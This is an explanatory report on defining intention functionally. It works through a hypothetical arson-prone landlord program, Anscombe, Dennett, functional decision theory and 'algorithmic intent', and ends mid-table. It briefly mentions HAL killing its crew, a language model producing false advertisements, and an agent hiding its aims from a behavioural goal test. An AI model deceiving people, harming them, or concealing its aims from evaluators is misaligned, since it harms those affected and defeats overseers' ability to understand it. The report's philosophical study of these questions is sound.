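# Defining intention by what a computation would output: functional accounts of what an agent intends

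## What intention, computation and capacity mean

A functional account of intention defines an intention by its causes, its effects and its relations to other mental states, regardless of what the agent is made of. Philosophers developed accounts of this kind for pain, belief and desire in the last third of the twentieth century. One blunt proposal in the same spirit, which this report calls the output definition, is that an agent intends a harm if the computation it carries out would, given the right inputs, produce the harmful act. The output definition combines ideas from people who were mostly working on other problems.

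Suppose an agent owns a building and would burn it down if and only if the insurance payout exceeded 20 units. The payout today is 5, so the building stands. On the output definition, the agent already intends arson. Many people would hesitate to agree, and this matters because moral evaluation is mainly about what people do intentionally. The Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* allows for exceptions, such as the drunk driver who injures someone by accident. Whether the hesitation is reasonable depends on distinctions that ordinary speech tends to blur.

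### Three uses of one word

In *Intention* (1957), the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe introduced the subject under three headings. For example, a woman who says in March that she is going to paint her kitchen in May expresses an intention for the future. When she sands the walls in May, she does so with the intention of painting them. She then brushes on the paint intentionally, but drips some on the floor by accident.

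Anscombe thought it implausible that the word "intention" is simply ambiguous. *A guide to Anscombe's Intention, §§1-31* (Speaks, 2004) contrasts it with "bank", whose two meanings, a riverside and a lender, need no common theory. A theory of intention ought to explain how planning to paint, sanding in order to paint and painting on purpose are related.

They do not always occur together. Donald Davidson at first believed that he needed no separate state of intending, because to give the intention with which someone acts is just to redescribe the act in terms of a desire and a belief about how the act serves it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) recounts that he changed his mind because of "pure intending", where the agent has not yet taken any step. For example, someone can intend to review a book without having opened it. People also act intentionally with no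 further intention, as when they drum their fingers on the table for no particular reason.

Most philosophers of action have since treated intention as a mental state and explained the other uses through it. A minority, inspired by Anscombe, holds that to intend to do something is already to be in the process of doing it, if only to a slight degree. In support of this view, it sounds right to say on Monday, "She is visiting the zoo on Thursday." But the view has trouble explaining a walker who intends to go home by the shortest route and has taken a wrong turn. She is no longer on that route, and it is hard to say what still makes it her aim, other than an intention in her head.

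At a payout of 5, the landlord has burnt nothing and is not out buying petrol, so it is neither burning anything intentionally nor doing something else with the further aim of burning. If it intends arson, this must be a pure intention for the future. On the minority view, it is doubtful that the landlord intends arson.

### Desire, prediction and aboutness

Michael Bratman, who treats intentions as parts of plans, concludes that even the strongest desire is not an intention, because it need not involve any commitment to act. A man on a diet, for example, can want the cake in front of him more than anything else in the room without having settled on eating it. Philosophers mostly agree, though, that whoever intends to do something wants to do it in a thin sense. A nephew who visits a tedious uncle out of duty doesn't look forward to the visit, but he wants to make it in the sense that he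 is trying to. On the usual view, a judgement about what is best is not an intention either, since a smoker can keep smoking after concluding that she ought to quit.

Prediction is harder to separate from intention, since one sentence can express either. Speaks uses Anscombe's example of a student who says, "I am going to fail this exam." If she is asked why and answers that she has failed every other exam in the course, she is giving evidence, and her remark was a prediction. If she answers that she wants to annoy her parents, she is giving a reason that makes failing attractive to her, and her remark expressed an intention.

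In another of Anscombe's examples, which the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy also uses, a shopper goes round a supermarket with a list while a detective follows him and writes down what goes into the basket. If the detective's list does not match the basket, he corrects the list, but if the shopper's list does not match, the shopper has to correct the basket. Intentions are like the shopper's list and predictions are like the detective's.

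Many philosophers think that intending to do something involves believing that one will do it, partly because "I intend to do it, but I might not" sounds peculiar. So an intention may include a prediction, but a prediction alone does not amount to an intention. An engineer who reads the landlord's program and says "it will burn the place down once the payout passes 20" is in the detective's position, and she may be right without having shown that the landlord intends anything.

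"Intentionality" is a technical term for the property of being about something, which is different from intending to do something. A belief that the kettle is boiling is about the kettle, but the person who holds it may not intend to do anything with the kettle. Intentions are also about things, but so are memories and fears. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) allows that we can view the internal states of a computing machine as representations, but adds that philosophers still argue over what they represent. Even if philosophers settled that and found a state in the landlord that is about fire, they would still have to ask whether the landlord intends to start a fire.

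### Ends, means and side effects

An end is what a person acts to achieve, and a means is what she does or brings about to achieve it. A side effect is a result she foresees that is neither her end nor a means to it. For example, a dentist drills a tooth to save it, knowing that the noise will frighten a child in the waiting room. Saving the tooth is her end, drilling is her means, and the child's fright is a side effect.

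In Anscombe's own example, a man moves his arm up and down to work a pump, works the pump to fill a house's water supply, and fills the supply with poisoned water to kill the people inside. Each description gives the intention with which he does what the previous one describes. In a variant, the man has a job pumping water, learns that the water is poisonous, and carries on. Asked why he is poisoning the household, he answers that he didn't care about that and was only doing his job.

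By Anscombe's test, this answer is not one that marks an action as intentional, though she also asks whether a man can settle what his intentions are merely by saying so. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, however, the hired man poisons the household intentionally, although he neither intends nor desires the harm. If that is right, harming people intentionally does not entail intending to harm them. On either view, if his answer is honest, the deaths are a side effect of his pumping.

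The two men make the same strokes and the same people die, but Anscombe's remarks on acting for an end suggest a way to tell them apart. Someone who does one thing so that another will happen cannot keep that intention while accepting that the other thing won't happen. If both men learned that the water was clean, the poisoner would lose his reason to pump, while the hired man would keep pumping for his wages.

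This somewhat supports the output definition, which also takes into account what an agent would do, not just what it does. But the poisoner's intention shows in when he would *stop*. The output definition requires only that the agent would do harm on some inputs, and both men meet that condition.

### Functionalism, functions and algorithms

Functionalism is the view that a mental state is the kind of state it is because of the role it plays in a system. Block (1996), in *What is Functionalism?*, compares minds with carburettors. Anything that mixes fuel and air in an internal combustion engine is a carburettor, whatever its parts. Similarly, pain might be the state that bodily injury tends to cause and that tends to produce anxiety, a belief that something is wrong with the body, a desire to be rid of the state and, unless some stronger desire intervenes, wincing. Functionalists admit that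 this account is oversimplified. In people, some pattern of nerve activity may play this role. A Martian would also be in pain if something else played the same role in it.

Block makes the idea exact with a tiny machine that keeps track of whether it has received an odd or an even number of 1s. It has two states, S1 and S2:

| Current state | Input | Output | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | 1 | "Odd" | S2 |
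| S2 | 1 | "Even" | S1 |

According to Block, the table fully defines S1. S1 is the state in which an input of 1 makes the machine output "Odd" and move to a second state, where another 1 makes it output "Even" and return to S1. Gears or transistors could realise S1. The same input gives different outputs depending on the machine's state, which depends on what it received before. For a system like this, "the right inputs" must therefore include its past inputs as well as the current one.

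Behaviourism, functionalism's older rival, identified mental states with dispositions to behave. On that view, believing that it will rain might be a disposition to take an umbrella. But someone who enjoys singing in the rain can believe that it will rain and leave the umbrella at home. What a belief leads someone to do depends on what else they believe and want, so functionalists include those other states in the definition. Block points out in *Troubles with Functionalism* that, on the functionalist view, a system could have every input-output relation that a behaviourist requires for a desire and still lack the desire, because it lacks the right internal states. The output definition sounds functionalist because it mentions a computation, but it tests only the output, so it may turn out to be a form of behaviourism.

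Functionalism lends some support to defining intention by what a computation would output. Suppose someone shouts "one" at a bucket of water twice. Afterwards, someone could pair the bucket's physical states with S1 and S2, and the heat it gives off with "Odd" and "Even", and claim that the bucket had been counting. Block replies that a real counting machine must also satisfy the conditionals in the table for inputs it never received. So what a system would do with other inputs is part of what it is computing now. In the same way, how the landlord would respond to a payout of 25 is a fact about the landlord today, even though the payout is 5.

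"Computation" can refer to a function, an algorithm or the physical system that runs the algorithm. Marr's *Vision* (1982) illustrates the difference with a supermarket cash register. The register adds, and addition is a function, a mapping from inputs to outputs, which takes 3 and 4 to 7 in any notation. An algorithm is a procedure for computing a function, such as writing the numbers in Arabic numerals, adding the rightmost digits and carrying when the sum exceeds 9. Different physical systems can run the same algorithm, so a child doing sums on paper may be following the same one as a register made of wires and transistors.

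There are usually several algorithms for one function. Some are faster, and some cope better with slight errors in the data. Marr observed that different algorithms tend to fail in very different ways when pushed to their limits, and he used such evidence to rule out his own first theory of how the brain computes depth from two eyes. He also thought that a full account should explain why a system computes the function it does. A cash register, for example, adds because we expect that the order of the goods won't change the total and that returning an item will cancel its price.

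The landlord's function outputs "fire" if the payout is above 20 and "no fire" otherwise. A two-row table would compute it, and so would a long deliberation about rebuilding costs, profit and the risk of prison that happened to arrive at the same threshold. A landlord who used the table and one who deliberated would have the same intentions if "the computation it carries out" means the function, but they might not if it means the algorithm.

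### Dispositions and abilities

A fragile vase is one that would break if it fell on a hard floor under otherwise ordinary conditions. Fragility is a disposition, a property that manifests under certain conditions. Simple if-then statements are poor definitions of dispositions, but they are adequate as an introduction. In *The Material Mind*, Kistler stresses that a thing can have a disposition that never manifests, as when a fragile vase sits on a shelf for a century and never falls. He also warns against crediting a disposition with the powers of its manifestation. For example, any French citizen over eighteen could become president of the republic, but this doesn't give them the president's powers.

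The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) reserves the word "ability" for powers that relate an agent to an action. Speaking French is therefore an ability, but understanding it is not, because understanding a sentence is not typically something one does. "Capacity" is another word for what an agent is able to do, whether or not it is inclined to do it or has decided to. Ability and inclination can each exist without the other. *Dispositional accounts of abilities* (Vetter and Jaster, 2017) mentions a person who can dance a samba while reciting the alphabet but has no disposition to do so. It also mentions the many people with a disposition to miss their first deadlines, which nobody would call an ability.

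A sleeping pianist can still play the piano in the sense that she has kept her training. This is a general ability. When she is awake and at a piano, she also has the specific ability, because nothing prevents her from playing, though she may not intend to play. Ability also involves control. Someone who rolls a six with a fair die doesn't control the result, so they were able to roll a six only in the thin sense that people are able to do whatever they actually do.

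Dispositions, abilities and intentions can all be described by saying what would happen under some condition. A fragile vase would break if it fell. On the traditional analysis of ability, a pianist who can play would play if she tried. Other things being equal, a person who intends to read tonight if there is nothing on the radio would read if there were nothing on.

"Would do harm, given the right inputs" has the same grammar, and what it describes depends on what counts as an input. If the input is an attempt at arson, the phrase describes an ability, which any caretaker with matches has. If the input is a number from the insurance company, the phrase seems to describe a disposition, like the vase's fragility. But if the landlord has already decided to burn the building and is only waiting for the number, it has an intention, and the same conditional is true of it. We have been told only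 that the conditional is true and the payout is 5, which leaves open whether the landlord intends to burn the building, is disposed to, or is only able to.

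## An intention as what a computation would output

"The right inputs" could mean any inputs, or only inputs of some relevant kind. It might also matter how the agent gets from the input to the harmful act. So there are at least three versions of the output definition, and they give different results in the landlord's case.

Let f be the function that the agent computes, so that f(i) is what it does on input i. "f(i) ⇒ H" is short for "f(i) is an act that brings about the harm H", and R is a class of relevant inputs. On each version, the agent intends H if and only if the condition in the table holds. (Without the "only if", we could use the definition to convict agents but never to clear them.)

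| Version | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | On some input, the agent's act brings about H | ∃i: f(i) ⇒ H |
| 2 | On some relevant input, the agent's act brings about H | ∃i ∈ R: f(i) ⇒ H |
| 3 | On some relevant input, the agent's act brings about H, and its processing represents the act as bringing about H and selects it for that reason | ∃i ∈ R: f(i) ⇒ H and S(i, H) |

S(i, H) stands for the condition about representing and selecting. Versions 1 and 2 depend only on the function, while Version 3 also depends on the algorithm. Version 3 therefore excludes, for instance, a lookup table that pairs payouts with acts but doesn't represent what the acts lead to.

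### The landlord's sums

Suppose the landlord's threshold of 20 comes from a tenant who would die in any fire. The landlord values a payout of p at p and the tenant's death at −20, and it cares about nothing else. Setting a fire is then worth p − 20, and refraining is worth 0. The landlord refrains when the payout is 10, because setting the fire would be worth −10, and sets the fire when the payout is 100, because doing so would be worth 80.

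Does it intend the tenant's death?

| Definition | Payout of 10 | Payout of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Version 2, where R is only the payout on offer | No | Yes |
| Version 2, where R is any payout up to 150 | Yes | Yes |
| Version 3, whatever R is | No | No |

The payout on offer doesn't appear in Version 1, so whether the landlord intends to kill can't depend on it. How much the landlord minds the death doesn't matter either. Even if it valued the death at minus a million, some payout would be large enough to outweigh that, so on Version 1 it would still intend to kill.

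Version 2 depends on how we choose R. If R contains only the payout on offer, we get what looks like the right answer at 10, but we no longer infer intentions from what an agent *would* do. If R contains every payout an insurer might plausibly offer, the landlord intends the death even at 10. We could also limit R to the payouts the landlord expects, or to those its designer had in mind, but Version 2 gives no reason to prefer any of these choices.

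One harmful output is also weak evidence of intention. A landlord that burned only at a payout of exactly 37 would satisfy Version 2 if 37 were in R, though most people would suspect a bug. *Agent*, a web page by researchers who study what makes AI systems dangerous, has a more demanding test. The page defines an agent as something that would strongly push the world towards certain states in any of a wide variety of environments. It argues that an agent must contain a model of the world to work out which environment it is in, because actions that help in one environment backfire in another. This suggests that success across a wide R is evidence of the inner processing that Version 3 requires, but it doesn't show that a single harmful output is.

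On Version 3, the landlord doesn't intend the death even at a payout of 100, when it burns the building and kills the tenant. Its processing assigns the death −20, so the death counts against burning. If the tenant moved out, the landlord would burn the building for a payout of 10. The landlord does burn the building in order to collect, so if H is the loss of the building, it intends H on Version 3 whenever R includes a payout above 20. Definitions built on causal models make this kind of calculation exact. The landlord may deserve blame for knowingly killing someone for a profit of 80 even if it didn't intend the death, though some readers will still find Version 3 too lenient.

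### Choices as abstract outputs

The idea that a choice is the output of a computation comes from decision theory, the study of which option a rational agent should take. Much of the argument is about Newcomb's problem. A transparent box A holds $1,000. A reliable predictor has already put $1,000,000 in a closed box B if she predicted that the agent would take only B, and has left B empty if she predicted that the agent would take both. Causal decision theorists take both boxes because nothing they do now can change what is in B, and they usually get only $1,000.

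Yudkowsky (2010), in *Timeless Decision Theory*, proposed that an agent should represent its own decision as the output of an abstract computation, which may run in more than one place. He begins with two calculators, one in Mongolia and one on Neptune, both about to multiply 678 by 987. Suppose someone has checked every transistor in both but hasn't done the multiplication, and knows only that the answer is 669186 or 669168. She might pay $1 for a bet that wins $10 if the Mongolian calculator shows 669186, and she might pay the same for a bet that the one on Neptune shows 669168. But she wouldn't pay ten cents for a bet that wins $100 if both happen.

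No signal passes between the calculators, and she already knows their physical states. Her beliefs about the two screens are connected because she expects both to show the answer to the same sum. Yudkowsky therefore represents that answer separately in his diagrams, though he denies that there is "a little Platonic calculation floating out in space somewhere".

He then replaces the calculators with Andy, a person whose mind runs on a computer. The predictor runs an exact copy of Andy on the same inputs to predict his choice. Barring a hardware fault, Andy and the copy will choose the same way. In *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky advises choosing as though one controls the output of the computation one implements, including the output of every other instance and simulation of it. If Andy follows this advice, he takes only box B and finds the million.

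*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) developed the idea into a theory on which a decision is the output of a fixed mathematical function. In one of its cases, an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against her psychological twin, who is in another room. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000, and if both defect, each gets $1,000. A lone defector gets $1,001,000 and leaves the other with nothing. A causal decision theorist defects, because defecting pays $1,000 more whatever the twin does. The twin reasons the same way, so each gets $1,000. A functional decision theorist asks how the reasoning she shares with her twin should conclude, and cooperates.

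Slightly simplified, the two rules are:

- Causal: choose the act a that maximises E(V | do(Act = a), x)
- Functional: choose the act a that maximises E(V | do(f(x) = a))

Here x is what the agent has observed and E(V) is the expected value of the outcome. "Do" means setting one item in the agent's model of the world directly and letting whatever depends on it change. A causal decision theorist sets her physical act, whereas a functional decision theorist sets the output of the function, which changes both the act and the prediction in her model. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, the functional decision theorist expects $990,000 from taking one box and $11,000 from taking both.

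### From choosing to intending

All of this is advice about how to choose. Yudkowsky and Soares call it a normative principle, and Levinstein and Soares present it in *Cheating Death in Damascus* as a rival to the leading theories of rational action. None of them offers it as an account of what intentions are, and turning it into one would require several additional premises.

Defining an intention as what a computation would output requires two assumptions. The first is that the agent decides by computing a function, though not necessarily the one the theory recommends. This is easy to grant for a program and harder for a person. The second is that deciding is forming an intention. That seems right for someone who decides in June to sell her car in August. But the output in these theories is an act, and a machine that strikes a match as soon as it finishes a calculation may never have settled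 on doing so beforehand.

Together, the two assumptions establish an intention only for the input the agent has received. The landlord with 100 on offer decides to burn, so it intends to burn, but nothing follows about the landlord with 10 on offer. To reach the output definition, we must add that an output the agent *would* give on some other input already counts as an intention now. The argument depends mostly on this premise, which is hard even to state in Yudkowsky's vocabulary. He distinguishes an algorithm, such as "multiply by 987", from a computation, such as 678 × 987, whose inputs are already filled in and which has one fixed output. In this sense, the landlord at 10 and the landlord at 100 carry out different computations, and neither would output anything else.

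Finally, we need a step from intending an act to intending its results. Functional decision theory doesn't need this step, because the agent scores each outcome as a whole. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, Newcomb's predictor "doesn't care how or why you one-box". Someone who leaves box A behind because she thinks it is cursed still gets the million if the predictor foresees her choice. Her reason doesn't affect her winnings, but it is what we are asking about when we ask what she intends. Version 3 includes her reason, but that part of it doesn't come from decision theory.

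The output definition and functional decision theory also differ in what they vary. When the landlord is offered 10, a functional decision theorist keeps the input at 10 and supposes that f(10) were "burn", whereas on the output definition we leave f alone and look at f(100). The supposition about f(10) is peculiar, because a function that gives "refrain" for 10 does so necessarily, just as 6288 + 1048 must be 7336. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they have no satisfying account of how to reason from such impossible suppositions, and Kocurek addresses this problem in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*. Schwarz (2018), in *On Functional Decision Theory*, asks why they don't instead suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses A", which is an ordinary claim that could be true or false. The output definition avoids the difficulty, because we can find out what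 f(100) is by offering the landlord 100.

Functional decision theory comes closest to the output definition when it deals with inputs that never arrive. In one case, a blackmailer has written a program that will publish a secret, costing her and her victim $1,000,000 each, unless the victim wires her $1,000. She runs it only if she predicts that the victim will pay. An agent that would refuse is never blackmailed, so how it would respond to blackmail greatly affects what happens to it, even though the blackmail never arrives. The blackmailer needs to know only what the agent would do, whereas in the toxin puzzle the prize is for the intention itself. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a formulation in which the agent chooses a policy, a mapping from observations to acts.

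If an agent has chosen the policy "refuse if a letter comes", it is fairly natural to say that it already intends to refuse. But an agent can have a policy without having chosen it. The landlord may never have considered what to do about a payout of 100, and may work out the answer from its values only when the offer arrives.

### Why the definition is tempting

Despite these gaps, one advantage of the output definition is that it applies to agents made of any material. Yudkowsky borrows a story from the AI researcher Hans Moravec in which tiny machines replace a patient's neurons one at a time, while she stays awake, until her mind can run on a computer. If she intended to leave her husband before the procedure, then on the output definition she still intends to afterwards, because she would respond to everything as she would have before. Someone who thought that intentions require nerve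 tissue would have to explain at what point in the replacement she lost that intention.

The definition also covers agents that are asleep or idle. A burglar who intends to rob a shop on Friday still intends to while she sleeps on Thursday, although she may not be thinking about the shop at all. The definition covers her because she would still get up and rob it. The same goes for the landlord between offers, as long as "the computation it carries out" includes one that it stands ready to carry out. The problem is that the sleeping burglar would also jump out of the window if the house caught fire, and she doesn't intend to do that.

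People can have aims that they don't admit, even to themselves. A manager might sincerely say that he rejects female applicants for lack of experience, yet he would hire a man with the same record. We can find this out by changing the name on a CV. On Versions 1 and 2, that is enough for him to count as intending to keep women out, if keeping them out is the harm. On Version 3 it may not be, because he would make the same rejections whether he wanted to keep women out or only wanted to please clients who he assumes prefer men.

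The definition places the intention before the act, as it must if we want to prevent harm. Suppose that the offer of 100 arrives on Monday and the landlord can't get petrol until Wednesday. On Tuesday nothing has burned, but many people would say that the landlord already intends to burn the building. Version 2 gives the same result if R is the payout on offer, since the landlord then has the intention from Monday. On Version 1, though, the landlord also had the intention on Sunday and every other day since somebody installed its program.

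### Two copies of one program

Suppose the landlord's program runs on two machines, one managing a building in Leeds and the other a building in Lyon. Both have an offer of 100. Do they share one intention, or does each have its own?

Two people who hope for rain share a hope in one sense, but each also has her own. Philosophers call the shared kind a type and the individual instances tokens. Yudkowsky and Soares use this distinction to explain their theory. They say a causal decision theorist imagines changing the token, her own act, while a functional decision theorist imagines changing the type. This makes sense for choosing, because neither landlord can burn its building while the other, on the same input, refrains. But if someone switches off the Leeds machine and wipes its memory, the Lyon landlord still intends to burn its building, which suggests that there were two intentions of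 one type.

The two landlords may soon stop being of one type. *Towards a New Decision Theory* describes a decision-maker as a program S that receives a string X, containing all its memories and sensory data, and has to choose an output Y. The landlords have the same S, but their X's differ as soon as one hears the rain in Leeds. Suppose the Leeds insurer cuts its offer to 10, and R is only the payout on offer. Then on Version 2 the Lyon landlord intends to kill and the Leeds landlord doesn't. Only Version 1 implies that they have the same intentions for as long as they run the same program.

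The two landlords' intentions also have different targets. Yudkowsky describes Mary and Norman, who each work out whether to chew gum for the sake of their health. Their questions are about different people, but he suggests that if we replace both names with "I", they are in a sense doing the same computation. That may be enough to predict one from the other. But if the Leeds building burned down by accident, the Leeds landlord would have nothing left to burn, while the Lyon landlord's building would still be standing.

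Suppose an insurer runs a third copy on an office computer to see what it would do with an offer of 100. It outputs "burn", but nothing happens because the computer isn't connected to anything. If the intention belonged to the function itself, the insurer's test would have created an agent that intends arson. All three versions avoid this result because they require an act that brings about the harm. But this requirement may also exclude real intentions. A gunman who doesn't know his gun can't fire may intend to kill, although nothing he would do with it would cause a death. A better definition would probably mention what the agent expects its act to bring about.

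There might be no fact about whether two machines run the same program. MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, imagines a foreign calculator that puts a minus sign in front of an answer exactly when ours would not. If the minus sign means the same to its users as it does to us, the foreign calculator computes a different function. If they use it to mark positive numbers, the two calculators differ only in notation. MacAskill thinks there are only two physical processes, and which algorithm they run depends on how we interpret their inputs and outputs.

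Versions 1 and 2 can partly avoid this objection, because the landlord's output is an act, and whether the landlord sets a fire doesn't depend on the notation. Version 3 is more exposed, because to apply it we have to know that the −20 in the landlord's memory stands for the tenant's death rather than, say, the cost of clearing the site, which would lead to the same fires at the same payouts.

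## Inferring intention from behaviour alone

To apply Version 3, someone has to look inside the landlord and work out what its −20 stands for. We rarely do this with people. A shop assistant who sees a man glance at the camera, slip a razor up his sleeve and head for the door concludes that he intends to steal it, without knowing anything about his brain. Some philosophers and AI researchers think an account of intention needs only what an observer can see.

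### The intentional stance

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, begins with the ways we predict what things will do. From the physical stance, we find out what a thing is made of and apply the laws of physics, as a cook does when she predicts the effect of leaving a pot on the burner. From the design stance, we ignore the materials and assume the thing will do what its designer meant it to do. Almost anyone can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery, though the prediction may fail if someone pumps the clock full of liquid helium.

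When we take the intentional stance toward a system, we treat it as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe, given its place in the world, and what it ought to want, given its purpose. Then we predict that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. For example, we can predict that a chess computer won't take a knight, because it knows that it would then lose a rook and it doesn't want to. We can do this without knowing anything about its program, and researchers who study deception by AI systems use the stance for much the same reason.

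Dennett claims that any system whose behaviour we can reliably predict by attributing beliefs and desires to it, over a wide range of cases, really has beliefs and desires. *Grokking the Intentional Stance* (jbkjr, 2021) retells Dennett's story of Martians who can predict everything humans do from physics alone. The Martians would not need to attribute beliefs and desires to humans, but they would miss a real pattern. For example, they could predict that two children will pull at opposite ends of a toy but not notice that both children want it.

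The landlord's behaviour fits such a pattern. If we suppose that it wants money and would give up 20 units to keep its tenant alive, we can predict what it will do at any payout. At 10, we predict that it will decide not to burn the building. So the stance gives us no reason to say that the landlord intends to burn the building at 10, even though we can also use it to predict what the landlord would decide at 100.

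Dennett applies the stance widely, to clams, thermostats and apple trees that are "cautious" about concluding that spring has come. He quotes an electrician who told him that lightning always wants to find the best way to ground. According to jbkjr, Dennett concedes that a thermostat's few beliefs could as easily be about the water level in a tank, because the same mechanism would control the water if connected to different equipment. As a system gains senses and ways of acting, fewer interpretations of its states fit. Dennett considers the difference between a thermostat and a person one of degree.

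### Deep Blue and HAL

In 1996 IBM's computer Deep Blue won a game of chess against the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Dennett (1996), in *Did HAL Commit Murder?*, argues that the credit belongs to Deep Blue and not to its main designer, Feng-hsiung Hsu, because Hsu didn't find the winning moves. While Kasparov was attacking its king, Deep Blue took a stray pawn elsewhere on the board. Dennett thinks Hsu would never have dared to do this. We explain the capture by saying that Deep Blue wanted the pawn and had worked out that it had time to take it.

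Criminal law usually requires a guilty mind as well as a harmful act, and a purpose can be enough to make a mind guilty. Dennett asks whether aims like those of the chess computer Deep Blue would be enough. "Not quite," he answers, though he finds it hard to say what is missing as long as Deep Blue only plays chess, since it can't even cheat. He thinks a morally responsible agent must also have beliefs about its own beliefs and desires about its own desires. HAL, the spaceship's computer that kills members of its crew in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, seems to meet this condition. For instance, it comments on its own thinking when it says it can't rid itself of a suspicion about the mission.

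If this is right, having an aim takes less than being open to blame. But Dennett bases this conclusion on how the machines produce their behaviour as well as on the behaviour itself. Deep Blue avoids searching the same line of play twice, which looks like self-monitoring, but he discounts this because its designers built it in as a fixed policy. He also points out that HAL could say "I'm afraid" either as a stock phrase or because of states that affect its processing much as emotions affect ours.

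### Algorithmic intent

In *Algorithmic Intent*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Zack M. Davis (2020) argues that whatever intent turns out to be, it is among the causes of optimised behaviour. Behaviour is optimised if it systematically brings about otherwise improbable results that rank high on some scale of preference. Davis draws an analogy with consciousness. Something must cause people to talk about their experiences, and Davis thinks consciousness, whatever it turns out to be, must be among the causes. We therefore shouldn't expect to meet a "zombie" that has no experiences but happens to talk about them for no reason.

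Davis uses sorting to show that we can recognise a process by what it does. A woman alphabetising her books works very differently from a computer running quicksort, a standard sorting program, but both compare items and place them according to which comes first. It would be silly to deny that the computer is sorting. Sorting therefore doesn't require intent, and we need something else to identify the cases that involve it.

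One such mark, which Davis takes from Alex Flint, is robustness to disturbance. If someone scrambles the shelf while the woman is out of the room, she notices when she returns and sorts the books again. But quicksort carries on if someone scrambles a part of the list it has already processed, and the list comes out wrong. Dennett similarly describes beliefs, desires and intentions as patterns that persist by absorbing disturbances, in a passage quoted in Lancaster University's *The intentional stance*.

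This approach can uncover aims that people don't know they have. Davis discusses a father who wants to talk calmly with his unruly teenage son but is afraid that he will lose control and make threats. The father tends to lose his temper precisely when staying calm isn't getting him what he wants, so we can predict his outbursts better if we suppose that they serve a purpose. By contrast, someone who makes a simple mistake, such as adding 143 and 28 and getting 161 because she forgot to carry the one, gains nothing from it and will correct it as soon as someone points it out.

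Davis admits we are reluctant to say the father *intends* to threaten his son, and proposes the term "algorithmic intent" for aims that show in a system's inputs and outputs, whether or not the system is conscious of them. The term extends the ordinary meaning of "intent", much as a child who knows only liquid water extends "water" on learning that ice is a form of it. A company might have a language model write many advertisements and run whichever one sells best. If that advertisement is false, Davis hopes a court wouldn't excuse the company because no human there had consciously meant to deceive.

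Algorithmic intent is harder to satisfy than Versions 1 and 2 of the output definition, because one harmful output isn't a pattern. But Viliam, a commenter on Davis's post, objected that it still covers too much. A man with white skin would "intend" to catch more vitamin D from the sun, even if he had never heard of vitamin D. This "intention" might even be robust to disturbance, since his distant descendants could evolve a different skin colour if the atmosphere changed.

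Another commenter, Said Achmiz, answered with the intentional stance. We should ascribe algorithmic intent only where ascribing an aim makes our description of what the system does much shorter. We can describe the man's skin perfectly well without ascribing an aim to it.

This works for the man, but less clearly for his lineage, which responds to sunlight over thousands of years. It also makes intention depend on which other descriptions we have. A programmer who knows that the landlord's whole program is "burn if the payout is above 20" gains nothing by ascribing an aim to it, while a neighbour who has never seen the program may gain a lot. It would be strange if whether the landlord intended arson depended on what the observer knew about the program.

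### Does intending require consciousness?

The sleeping burglar isn't conscious of her intention, but she can think about it when she wakes up, so someone could still hold that only conscious beings can intend anything. John Searle held a view of this kind. He thought a mental state can be about something only if it could, at least in principle, become conscious. On his view, since intentions are about things, a chess computer that could never be conscious would only behave *as if* it intended to win.

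Dennett notes that the law doesn't require a murderer to feel guilt or any other emotion, and that the unemotional Mr Spock of *Star Trek* could therefore have a guilty mind. But Spock is presumably conscious, so the example shows only that intentions don't require emotions.

Davis's post opens with someone who says he wasn't afraid to tell the truth but merely anticipated negative consequences, and who is then asked what he thinks fear is. Richard Kennaway replied in the comments that fear is an emotional response to such consequences, and that a person can anticipate them without it. If intention were like fear, a system might show the whole pattern of behaviour without having the intention. But intention seems less tied to feeling. A commuter who intends to catch the 8:15 needn't feel anything in particular about it, and may walk to the station thinking about something else.

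On a functional account, consciousness matters only if it contributes to what intentions do. It may help people report and revise their plans, for example, but perhaps an unconscious mechanism could do that too. Searle rejected functionalism, so this wouldn't persuade him. The functional account explains why people who want to measure intention from behaviour usually leave consciousness aside.

### Three attempts at measurement

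One way to test whether an agent has a goal G is to block the best route to it. An experimenter lists the agent's possible actions and uses a causal model to find the action *a* that makes G most likely, the one with the highest P(G | do(*a*)). If the agent chooses anything else, the test ends. If it chooses *a*, she tells it that *a* would fail and lets it choose again from the remaining actions. The more rounds the agent gets through, the more reason she has to think it is pursuing G. A rock has no actions to choose from. An ant might walk towards some sugar and go round an obstacle, and a person would usually get through more rounds than the ant.

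Suppose the landlord's payout is 100, G is the tenant's death, and, of the landlord's options, a fire is the most likely to cause it. The landlord chooses the fire and passes the first round. The experimenter then tells it that the tenant would escape. A murderer would look for another method, but the landlord sets the fire anyway, so it fails this round. If G is instead collecting the insurance money, the landlord passes more rounds. When told that matches won't work, it tries a candle, and then the wiring. These results agree with Version 3, and the experimenter gets them without looking inside the agent.

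The test's result depends on an agent's ability as well as its aim. A burglar who can't think of a second way into a house will fail the test, although he still wants to get in. Other aims can also interfere. A woman who wants to inherit her uncle's money may refuse to poison him, even if that is the surest way to get it. If an agent knows about the test and wants to hide its aims, the result may be useless as evidence of them.

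In *The structure of intentional action*, Pandžić, Broersen and Aarts (2026) propose computing five quantities from a record of an agent's actions and the events around it, without naming a goal. They use information theory, the mathematics of how much we can learn about one thing from another.

| Feature | What they compute | Value they expect for intentional action |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict | How uncertain the next action is, given current events | Fairly high |
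| Control | How much less likely events had made the action that the agent took | Negative for several events |
| Memory | How much past actions tell us about the next one | High |
| Endogeny | How much any single event adds to what the previous action tells us about the next one | Near zero |
| Complexity | How much events tell us together that they don't tell us separately | Very high |

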